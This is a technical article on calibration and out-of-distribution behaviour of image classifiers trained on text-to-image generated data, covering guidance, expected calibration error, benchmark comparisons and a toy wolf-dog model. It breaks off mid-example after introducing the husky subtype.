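# Calibration and out-of-distribution behavior of perception models trained on generated images

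## Generated training images, confidence and calibration error

Perception models are neural networks that turn images into labels. A classifier names the main thing in a picture, a detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. All three usually learn from photographs labeled by hand, which is slow and expensive. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifiers, has about 1.3 million labeled training images in 1,000 classes. Since 2022, many researchers have tried the cheaper method of typing a class name into a text-to-image model, collecting as many pictures as they want, and using the class name as the label.

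A perception model also attaches a probability to each answer, and other systems act on that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If its detection network is unsure whether something is in the way, the car should rely on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. This only works if the probability matches how often the network is right. Training on generated images can worsen that match, both on ordinary photographs and on photographs that look unlike the training data.

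Here, a generated image is one made by a learned generative model, such as a text-to-image model, while a simulated image comes from a graphics engine or a video game. "Synthetic image" covers both. A generated-only model, also known in the literature as a "synthetic clone", is a perception model trained on generated images and no real ones.

### From a class name to a labeled picture

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, built whole replicas of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model. Their procedure is still the basic one:

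1. Write a prompt for a class. The simplest prompt is the class name alone.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
3. The generator starts from random noise. A denoising network removes a little of the noise at each step (50 steps by default), and the encoded prompt steers every step.
4. A decoder turns the result into pixels.
5. The class in the prompt becomes the label of the picture.

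Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that takes far less computation than denoising the pixels directly. No step in the process checks that the finished picture shows the intended class.

Prompts vary considerably. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the range with the tench, a freshwater fish. The prompt can be "Tench" alone, the name plus its broader categories ("cyprinid fish"), a template such as "a photo of the large tench", or the name plus a caption ("Tench, a man holding a fish"). A second model writes the captions by describing real ImageNet photographs, so a caption-based dataset gets its variety from the real images it is supposed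 to replace. Sariyildiz and colleagues avoided real images and added variety by combining each class with 365 types of scene from Places, a scene-recognition dataset.

The other main setting is guidance, which pushes each image harder toward its prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the usual method. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler then exaggerates the difference:

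$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z, c) = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy image and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary sampling with the prompt. As $w$ grows, the sampler behaves roughly as if it drew images with probability proportional to $p(z \mid c)\,p(c \mid z)^w$. Because $p(c \mid z)$ is the probability that a classifier would assign to the right class, guidance favors images that clearly belong to their class over borderline ones. Ho and Salimans showed this in a toy example with three overlapping classes. As guidance increased, each class moved away from its neighbors and shrank into a smaller region. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety in another toy example, where outliers disappeared and the samples clustered in the center of the data.

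Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale is 7.5, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$ because its software uses 1 to mean no guidance. Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered the scale to 2.0 and got slightly worse-looking but more varied pictures. Fan and colleagues studied this trade-off across 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance, with 1.3 million images for each. As they raised guidance, the pictures became easier to recognize but less varied, and classifiers trained on them first improved and then got worse. The useful range was 1.5 to 10 for Stable Diffusion but only 1 to 2 for Google's Imagen, so guidance settings do not carry over between generators.

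Most of the calibration evidence comes from models trained on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 in one pipeline. Each generator produced 100,000 images for 200 ImageNet classes, mostly at guidance 2.0 and 50 steps. With class names as prompts, the newer generators tended to produce less accurate classifiers, even though their images looked better and followed prompts more closely. Detailed captions recovered part of the loss. The study also measured density (how tightly generated images cluster near real ones) and coverage (the share of real images that have a generated image nearby). It did not measure calibration, so the newest generators' effect on confidence can only be inferred.

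*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) sorts models trained only on generated images into three families. Supervised models learn to predict the class in the prompt, as above. Self-supervised models learn, without class labels, to give similar internal representations to images from the same prompt. Multi-modal models learn to match images with captions. The paper's self-supervised example, SynCLR, learned from 600 million generated images, but the researchers turned it into a classifier by adding a final layer and fitting it on the ImageNet dataset. The layer that produces SynCLR's confidence was therefore fitted on real photographs, so any good calibration may not come from the generated images alone.

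### Simulated images and driving world models

In simulation, the label comes from the program that draws the scene. For *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) captured street scenes from the game Grand Theft Auto V. The game engine tracks the position of every nearby car and records which pixels belong to vehicles, so the researchers could get boxes without human labeling. The raw boxes were too loose, so the researchers tightened them by tracing the outline of the vehicle pixels, then used the engine's depth record to separate a car from a truck that overlapped it on screen. These labels can have technical flaws, but they describe the scene that the engine drew. The pictures are weaker because they have less variety of light, color and texture than real streets. The researchers concluded that a single simulated image is less useful for training than a real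 one.

A text-to-image model produces no such record of its scene, and the label repeats the prompt. Driving world models, which generate video of traffic, fall between these two cases. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) renders lane lines, road edges and 3D vehicle boxes as a simple guide video, then uses a generator to turn it into a realistic scene. The same lines, edges and boxes serve as labels. They are still instructions that the generator may follow imperfectly, so the pipeline ends with a vision-language model (a model that reads images and text together) that removes poor samples.

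A third option is to label the images after generating them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues did this in a side experiment on detection, running the segmentation model SAM3 on the generated images to get boxes and masks. Labels made this way include SAM3's mistakes.

### From scores to confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

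$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. Suppose three classes get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Double the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and the top probability becomes 0.87. The prediction is the same and so is the order of the classes, but the confidence has jumped by 20 points. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, uses the same fact in reverse.)

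Training tends to raise confidence scores. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and it keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the easiest way left to reduce the loss is to become more confident. They observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by the loss on test images, even as its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

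### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence equals its actual rate of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

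Few predictions in a finite test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large dip may come from only a few images.

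Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is its mean confidence. Each bin counts in proportion to its size. Take 100 predictions that fall into two groups:

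| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.09, so confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average. All of this error comes from the predictions in which the model was most confident.

ECE takes absolute values, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score. The overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction of the error. In the example, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.72, so the gap is +0.09. The gap equals the ECE here because no bin is underconfident.

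### How ECE can mislead

ECE depends on the number of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, the ECE for the same predictions is about 0.18, or about 0.24 if a prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of the two bins it borders. In both ten-bin calculations, one wrong prediction at confidence 0.92 is alone in its bin and contributes 0.10 to the ECE.

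Nine predictions is an extreme case, and the effect in real studies is smaller. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. In image segmentation, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20 to 50 bins and found the same ranking of methods. Vision studies commonly use 15 or 20 bins. A difference of a few thousandths between two papers may come from the binning, but a model with twice the ECE of another is very likely worse calibrated.

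*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as one of ECE's faults that it tends to shrink as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. With 7,500 test images in 15 equal bins, chance alone can move each bin's measured accuracy by about two percentage points.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If 33 of the 40 predictions at confidence 0.60 in the table above were right, the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and its ECE with separate bins would be 0.18. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.81, so the ECE would be zero. The overconfidence gap can never detect this kind of cancellation, because it amounts to a one-bin calculation. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows more generally that, with unlimited data,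 binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it. With limited data, more bins bring more noise. Once the bins are fine enough to pick up the error, quadrupling their number roughly halves the strength of the signal available to a statistical test.

Finally, a model can get a perfect ECE without learning anything about the images. In Pavlovic's example, the test set has seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. So ECE means little without accuracy. Many studies also report the negative log-likelihood (the training loss, measured on test images) or the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer), which both penalize a model that cannot tell classes apart.

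This standard form of ECE also uses only the top prediction. Two models may both predict "no creature" with the same confidence while one puts the remaining probability on "animal" and the other on "person". ECE treats these predictions the same, though a car using them should probably respond differently to each.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers use "out of distribution" (OOD) for two different situations. The first is distribution shift, where the test images show classes the model was trained on, but in a form missing from its training data, such as a sketch of a dog or a dog in fog. A correct answer exists, so accuracy and ECE both apply. The second is OOD detection, where the image shows something outside all the model's classes, such as a plant species it was not trained to classify. Any class the model predicts is wrong, so it should decline to answer.

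Singh and colleagues use the label "OOD" for two different tests. Their calibration test uses drawings and difficult photographs of ImageNet classes, while their detection test uses scenes from SUN397 and Places365 and images of plants and animals from iNaturalist. Sariyildiz and colleagues took the scene names for their prompts from Places365, so a model trained with their pipeline has already seen generated versions of those scenes as backgrounds.

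The simplest detector uses confidence directly. It accepts an image as a known class if the top probability is at or above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. There are two standard measures of how well this works:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
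- FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class images, and reports the share of unknown images that also get in. Lower is better. At an FPR@95 of 0.60, six in ten unknown images pass as known.

Good calibration does not guarantee good detection, or vice versa. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of a well-calibrated model's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged but greatly increase its ECE.

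### The ImageNet test sets

Most results for classifiers come from one family of real-image test sets, all of which use ImageNet classes. Several cover only some of the 1,000 classes.

- **ImageNet validation:** 50,000 photographs from the same collection effort as the training images; the usual "in-distribution" test.
- **ImageNet-V2:** 10,000 newer photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure.
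- **ImageNet-Sketch:** black-and-white sketches of the classes.
- **ImageNet-R:** "renditions" such as cartoons, paintings and sculptures.
- **ImageNet-A:** 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected because a standard ResNet-50 classifier gets them wrong.
- **ObjectNet:** photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds.
- **ImageNet-C and related corruption sets:** validation images with artificial damage such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, at five levels of severity. A 3D version adds effects that depend on the depth of the scene.

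### Some modern models are underconfident

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a small network from the 1990s with a 110-layer ResNet. The old network's confidence matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. Across their experiments, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with depth and width, and when they used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For years afterwards, the standard summary was that modern networks are overconfident.

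Some recent image models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three established ones (ResNet, the Vision Transformer or ViT, and Swin). They measured expected calibration error (ECE) using 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions. On ImageNet validation images, the recent models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

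Shifted images usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model and improves that of an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. As image corruption grew heavier, the recent models lost accuracy, yet their ECE fell. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but at the two heaviest levels of corruption it left EVA worse calibrated than it was without scaling.

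The study suggests that the cause is some mix of design, very large pretraining sets and newer training techniques, but it did not test these separately. Pretraining alone does not explain it, because the ViT was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and its results still resemble those of the older models. When the models were retrained on medical images and tested on corrupted images of skin lesions, calibration worsened along with accuracy as usual, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT.

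Other recent work also suggests that calibration has not improved steadily. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 83 models from the CLIP family, which learn from image-caption pairs, with 127 other ImageNet models. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated, and their calibration clearly depended on the source and amount of their training data. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of recent vision-language models on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and the larger ones were no better than the smaller ones.

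Singh and colleagues tested two supervised models trained only on generated images, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. Both designs belong to the older group in Hekler and colleagues' comparison. Their calibration is best judged against models of the same design trained on real images, since almost any model of these designs would look overconfident next to a low-confidence model like ConvNeXt.

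## Calibration of classifiers trained only on generated images

The most complete calibration measurements for models trained only on generated images come from a benchmark by Singh and colleagues, published in the CVPR 2024 workshops. They collected four models trained on Stable Diffusion images and compared them with nine strong models trained on real images. The table lists all thirteen with their accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

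| Type | Trained on generated images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | SynResNet50, 1.2 million images (42.9%); SynViT-B, 16 million images (51.0%) | ResNet-50 (80.1%), ViT-B (76.8%), Swin-B (83.1%), DeiT-III (84.6%), ConvNeXt (85.5%) |
| Self-supervised | SynCLR, 600 million images (80.5%) | MAE (67.6%), MoCo v3 (76.7%), DINOv2 (84.5%) |
| Image-text | SynCLIP, 371 million images (55.1%) | CLIP (68.3%) |

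Each type arrives at its confidence differently.

- **Supervised models** output a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SynResNet50 is Sariyildiz and colleagues' model, trained on their prompts with added scenes. SynViT-B comes from Fan and colleagues, who used class names alone as prompts.
- **Self-supervised models** get their confidence from the added final layer. For SynCLR and its three baselines alike, the researchers trained this layer on real ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs and kept the best of ten learning rates.
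- **Image-text models** compare an image with a short text for each class and pick the closest match. They multiply the similarity scores by a number learned in training, then apply softmax. They need no ImageNet labels.

The researchers computed ECE with 20 bins on three test sets: the ordinary ImageNet photographs, the cartoons and paintings of ImageNet-R, and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. The benchmark also covers shape bias, image corruption and OOD detection.

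The paper gives the size of SynViT-B's training set as about one million images in one passage and 16 million in a table. The model's accuracy shows which figure is correct, because the version trained on 16 million images scores 51% and the version trained on one million scores 44%.

### Results on the three test sets

Singh and colleagues conclude that models trained only on generated images are "mostly well calibrated" on ordinary ImageNet photographs and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R. They are poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A. Models trained on real images are also poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, though generally less so.

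The paper's proposed explanation is that Stable Diffusion learned from pictures on the web, the same source as the ImageNet photographs and the ImageNet-R cartoons. The odd photographs in ImageNet-A are rare online, so the generator seldom produces anything like them. The paper does not test this idea.

The same paper also lists calibration among the measures on which supervised generated-only models lag behind. This is compatible with the favorable statement, which covers all three types of model together. The paper shows the thirteen-model comparison only as scatter plots of ECE against test error, but separate tables give exact ECEs for two of the generated-only models on ImageNet. SynViT-B has an ECE of 0.28 and SynCLIP has 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a CLIP model trained on real images.

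An ECE of 0.28 is very high. Hekler and colleagues tested a ViT trained on real images, and its ECE was 0.038. The choice of bins cannot explain a gap that large. Even SynCLIP's 0.16 is good only compared with other CLIP models.

### More images and richer prompts

The benchmark's most detailed calibration results cover twelve versions of SynViT-B, which differ in the prompts and number of training images. Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy, then ECE.

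| Prompt | 1 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Class name and caption | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.16 |
| 80 templates | 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.23 |

Using more images and prompting with captions instead of class names both lower ECE, but prompts matter more. With class names, sixteen times as many images lowered ECE by 0.05. Switching from class names to captions at one million images lowered it by 0.08. The two changes also work better together, since extra images lowered ECE by 0.09 with captions.

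Most of the benefit of extra images comes between one and four million. Fan and colleagues, who trained these models, found that the loss on real photographs also departed from its earlier trend at around four million. They suspected that the ViT-B network was too small to benefit from more data, and a larger network kept improving up to eight million images. The plateau in ECE may therefore partly reflect the size of the classifier.

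Richer prompts produce more varied images. Fan and colleagues measured this by generating 50 images per class and running them through a strong classifier trained on real images. Recognizability is how well the classifier identifies the intended class, and diversity is how widely the images of a class spread in the classifier's internal representation. At a guidance scale of 2.0, images generated from class names scored 0.60 for recognizability and 0.72 for diversity, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 for captions and 0.51 and 0.79 for the 80 templates.

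Captions give clearly better calibration than templates, even though templates produce more variety. Images generated from captions lose less recognizability, and their variety resembles that of the test images because the captions describe real ImageNet photographs. The ECE of 0.16 is therefore a best case. Anyone without real photographs to describe has to use class names or templates, where the lowest ECE is 0.23.

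The table also allows a rough estimate of the models' average confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives 0.51 + 0.28 = 0.79 for the class-name model trained on 16 million images, and 0.76 for the caption model trained on the same number. The estimates for all twelve models fall between 0.75 and 0.80, although their accuracy ranges from 0.44 to 0.60. If these estimates are right, more images and better prompts raised accuracy but left average confidence almost unchanged.

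That is a little surprising, because models trained on larger datasets saw each image fewer times. Under Fan and colleagues' schedule, the one-million model saw each image about 390 times and the four-million model about 290 times. If the schedule continued in the same way, the 16-million model saw each image about 120 times. Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a network that keeps raising its confidence after it already classifies its training images correctly, which would suggest lower confidence with fewer repeats.

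The estimate depends on the direction of the error, which ECE does not measure. If the twelve models were underconfident instead, their mean confidence would be between 0.11 and 0.44. Overconfidence is more likely, because generated test images are much easier for such models than real ones. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 correctly classified 79.6% of new images from that generator and 45.5% of real photographs.

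Fan and colleagues' training recipe could still produce underconfident classifiers. Its loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the scores are not trained jointly for use in a softmax. The recipe also uses mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by blending pairs of images and their labels.

### Separating low accuracy from poor calibration

A model with low accuracy can still have a low ECE, for example if it is right half the time and its confidence is 50%. SynViT-B's ECE of 0.28 is therefore a calibration failure, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the generated images.

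Models with equal accuracy can differ in calibration. The class-name model trained on eight million images and the caption model trained on one million both reach 50% accuracy, but their ECEs are 0.29 and 0.25. The template model trained on 16 million images and SynCLIP both reach 55%, with ECEs of 0.23 and 0.16. Accuracy explains part of the difference in calibration between models, and the prompts and the type of training explain some of the rest.

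Losses on real photographs support the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues trained two ViT-B models on 1.3 million generated images each. The first model's images were generated from prompts written by a language model, and the second's from seven prompt templates with much stronger guidance. Both models classified 38.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but their losses were 3.27 and 4.17, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 3.8% and 1.5% for the correct class. The loss also depends on how well a model ranks its second and third guesses, so it is weaker evidence about calibration than ECE.

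The cleanest comparison between real and generated training images is for CLIP, because Fan and colleagues trained both versions with the same settings and the same number of captions.

| Captions | Generated images: accuracy / ECE | Real images: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.22 |
| 128 million | 0.51 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.19 |
| 256 million | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.16 |
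| 371 million | 0.55 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.14 |

At the largest size, the generated-only model is 11 points less accurate than the real-image model, but its ECE is only 0.02 higher. If both models are overconfident throughout, mean confidence is about 0.71 for the generated-only model and 0.80 for the real-image model. This lower confidence would offset most of the accuracy gap and keep the two models' calibration close.

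No calibration comparison exists between SynViT-B and a real-image model trained with the same recipe. Singh and colleagues took the real-image baselines from a public model library, and those models were trained with other recipes. Fan and colleagues trained a ViT-B on real ImageNet photographs with the same settings as the generated-only models, but the benchmark's ECE table leaves it out. The recipe could therefore account for part of the gap between SynViT-B and the real-image ViT-B baseline.

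Accuracy affects ECE most on ImageNet-A. ECE is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so a model that is almost always wrong can have a low ECE only if its confidence is also very low. Fan and colleagues' class-name model trained on 16 million images was right on 8.6% of ImageNet-A, and their real-image ViT-B on 18.7%. If both models had a mean confidence of 0.5 there, their ECEs would be at least 0.41 and 0.31, and the ten-point difference between these minimums would come entirely from accuracy.

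On ImageNet-R, the same class-name model was right 51.8% of the time, slightly more often than on ordinary photographs, while the real-image model was right only 42.2% of the time. The comparison with ordinary photographs is approximate because ImageNet-R covers fewer classes. Still, the generated-only model was no less accurate on cartoons and paintings, so it is unsurprising that its calibration was better there than on ImageNet-A.

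### Real data behind the better-calibrated models

The generated-only models with the best calibration all used some real data. SynCLR is the clearest example, because its final layer learned from real labels how reliable the features are on real images. SynViT-B could not learn this. SynCLR's good calibration therefore shows that features learned from generated images can support reliable confidence once real labels are available. Training the same layer on generated images and comparing the two ECEs would show how much the real labels contributed, but Singh and colleagues did not run that test.

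SynCLIP needed no ImageNet labels, but Stable Diffusion generated its images from the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The captions therefore reflected the variety of real web images, just as the captions for the best ViT-B models reflected the variety of ImageNet photographs.

The class-name and template models come closest to training without real images, and they have the highest ECEs, at 0.28 and 0.23 with 16 million images. They still depend on real photographs indirectly, because the generator was trained on them.

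### Newer generators

No one seems to have published ECE figures for classifiers trained on images from 2025 or 2026 generators. The newer studies mostly report only accuracy or error rates.

The accuracy results give reason to expect worse calibration. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the generator that produced its training data, using class names as prompts.

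| Training images | Accuracy on the generator's own images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0% on the real test set. For the Qwen-Image classifier, a confidence of 0.98 would be accurate on generated images but far too high on real ones. A developer who checked calibration only on held-out generated images would miss this error. How far these classifiers' confidence drops on real photographs is unknown.

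A smaller study, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), gives more hopeful results for tests on generated images. It used 10,400 real ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described the photographs, and the descriptions served as prompts for image generators. The study shows that networks can exist that do well on the generated images and very badly on the real ones. In ordinary training, however, the error on generated images gave at least a rough indication of the error on real images. Using detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts may explain some of the contrast with the class-name results above. A rough estimate of real error is still a poor basis for setting confidence, which has to match accuracy numerically.

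The newest direct evidence on calibration comes from medicine. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator, to make chest X-rays, kidney CT scans and photographs of the retina. For pneumonia, they generated 300 X-rays, half of them showing the disease, and trained a ResNet-50 on 220 of them. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it had seen real photographs but no real medical images. They trained a second network on the same number of real X-rays and tested both on X-rays from real patients.

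The two networks separated sick from healthy patients about equally well. On one set of 14,863 X-rays, the network trained on generated images had an AUROC of 0.877 and the other had 0.908, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers drew smoothed calibration curves for the predicted risk of disease, a form of reliability diagram, instead of using ECE. For pneumonia and kidney stones, the curve of the network trained on generated images was closer to the diagonal. In the other tasks, this network had no consistent advantage and tended to overestimate risk.

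Overestimating risk differs from the overconfidence that ECE measures in classifiers with many classes. If a network predicts a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.1 for a healthy patient, it overestimates the risk, but its confidence in the correct answer, "healthy", falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The share of training images that show disease can also cause overestimation. Half of the training images showed disease in the pneumonia and kidney-stone experiments, but only 21% of the real CT scans in the kidney-stone test did. A network trained on an even split will tend to overestimate risk in a population where disease is less common, whether its training images are real or generated.

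## Why typical-looking training images inflate confidence

Among the generated-only models in the previous section, those trained on images from class-name prompts had the worst calibration. Such prompts also give less varied pictures than captions or templates do. The main proposed explanation connects the two facts. Asked for a dog, a generator mostly returns clear, centered, unmistakable dogs, and the awkward pictures that would hold a classifier's confidence down are missing from its training set. Step by step:

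1. The generator produces mostly typical examples of each class.
2. The classes therefore overlap less than they do in real photographs.
3. Every generated image carries a hard label, which gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0. A classifier can still learn moderate confidence from hard labels if similar-looking images carry different labels. When 38 of 100 similar images say "wolf" and 62 say "dog", the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.62. With little overlap between classes, such conflicts are rare.
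4. The classifier becomes very confident even close to the boundary between two classes, where many real photographs lie.

Steps 1 and 2 have good experimental support. The evidence for steps 3 and 4, which concern confidence, is thinner.

### How guidance removes borderline images

Guidance contributes to the first two steps. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved this for Gaussian mixtures, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. When a guided and an unguided sample start from the same noise, the guided one ends with at least as high a true probability of belonging to its class, and that probability approaches 1 as guidance grows. With a deterministic sampler, guidance also never increases the samples' entropy, a measure of their spread. The proofs assume a perfect denoising network. The result on class probability also requires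 round clouds of equal size and either two classes or class centers that lie in nearly unrelated directions.

When these conditions fail, strong guidance can split a class's samples into two groups, which would leave out the most typical examples of that class. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample, which has three classes in a row, this can happen to the middle class when the sampler takes discrete steps, as all practical samplers do.

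Experiments on real image collections show the same loss of variety. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) guided the generator with a separate classifier and found that guidance raised precision (roughly, the share of generated images that look like real ones) and lowered recall (the share of real images that resemble some generated one). However, in the ImageNet experiments of *What does guidance do?* (2024), very strong guidance made images atypical by pushing pixel values outside the valid range.

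### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier has to tell wolves from dogs using a single number $x$, which measures how dog-like a picture looks. The two classes are equally common. In real photographs, $x$ averages −1 for wolves and +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Generated images have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5, so they are too typical of their class.

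A classifier that learns its training data perfectly will output the logarithm of the odds of dog against wolf. For two bell curves with the same spread $s$, this score is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{dog}\mid x)}{p(\text{wolf}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}$$

A classifier trained on real photographs, with $s = 1$, has a score of $2x$, and one trained on generated images, with $s = 0.5$, has a score of $8x$. Both scores change sign at $x = 0$, so the classifiers give the same answer for every picture and are right on 84% of real photographs. At $x = 0.25$, the classifier trained on real photographs has a confidence of 0.62, which is the true probability that its answer is right for a real photograph. The one trained on generated images has a confidence of 0.88.

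The table shows how the error grows as the generated images become more alike. The last three columns refer to real photographs.

| Spread of generated images | Learned score | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as real) | $2x$ | 84% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | $3.6x$ | 91% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | $8x$ | 98% | 84% | 0.96 | 0.12 |
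| 0.25 | $32x$ | over 99.9% | 84% | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on new generated images in every row, and the error appears only on real photographs. At a spread of 0.5, for example, its accuracy and mean confidence on generated images are both 0.98.

If guidance also pushes the class averages apart, as it did in Ho and Salimans' toy example, the score becomes even steeper. With generated averages of −1.5 and +1.5 and a spread of 0.5, the score would be $12x$. The boundary would stay at zero, and accuracy on real data would stay at 84%.

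This kind of overconfidence is easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides the score by a constant. Here, dividing by 4 turns $8x$ back into $2x$, which is correct for every real photograph. Finding the right divisor requires some labeled real images.

Shrinkage alone cannot explain the worst results in the previous section. In this example, accuracy stays at 84% and confidence cannot exceed 1, so the overconfidence gap cannot exceed 0.16. SynViT-B, which was trained only on generated images, had an ECE of 0.28 and classified only about half of ImageNet photographs correctly.

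### A subtype the generator never draws

Now suppose that one in ten real dog photographs shows a husky, and that huskies look like wolves, so their values of $x$ also average −1 with a spread of 1. The generator never produces a husky when prompted for a dog, so the classifier still learns the score $8x$.

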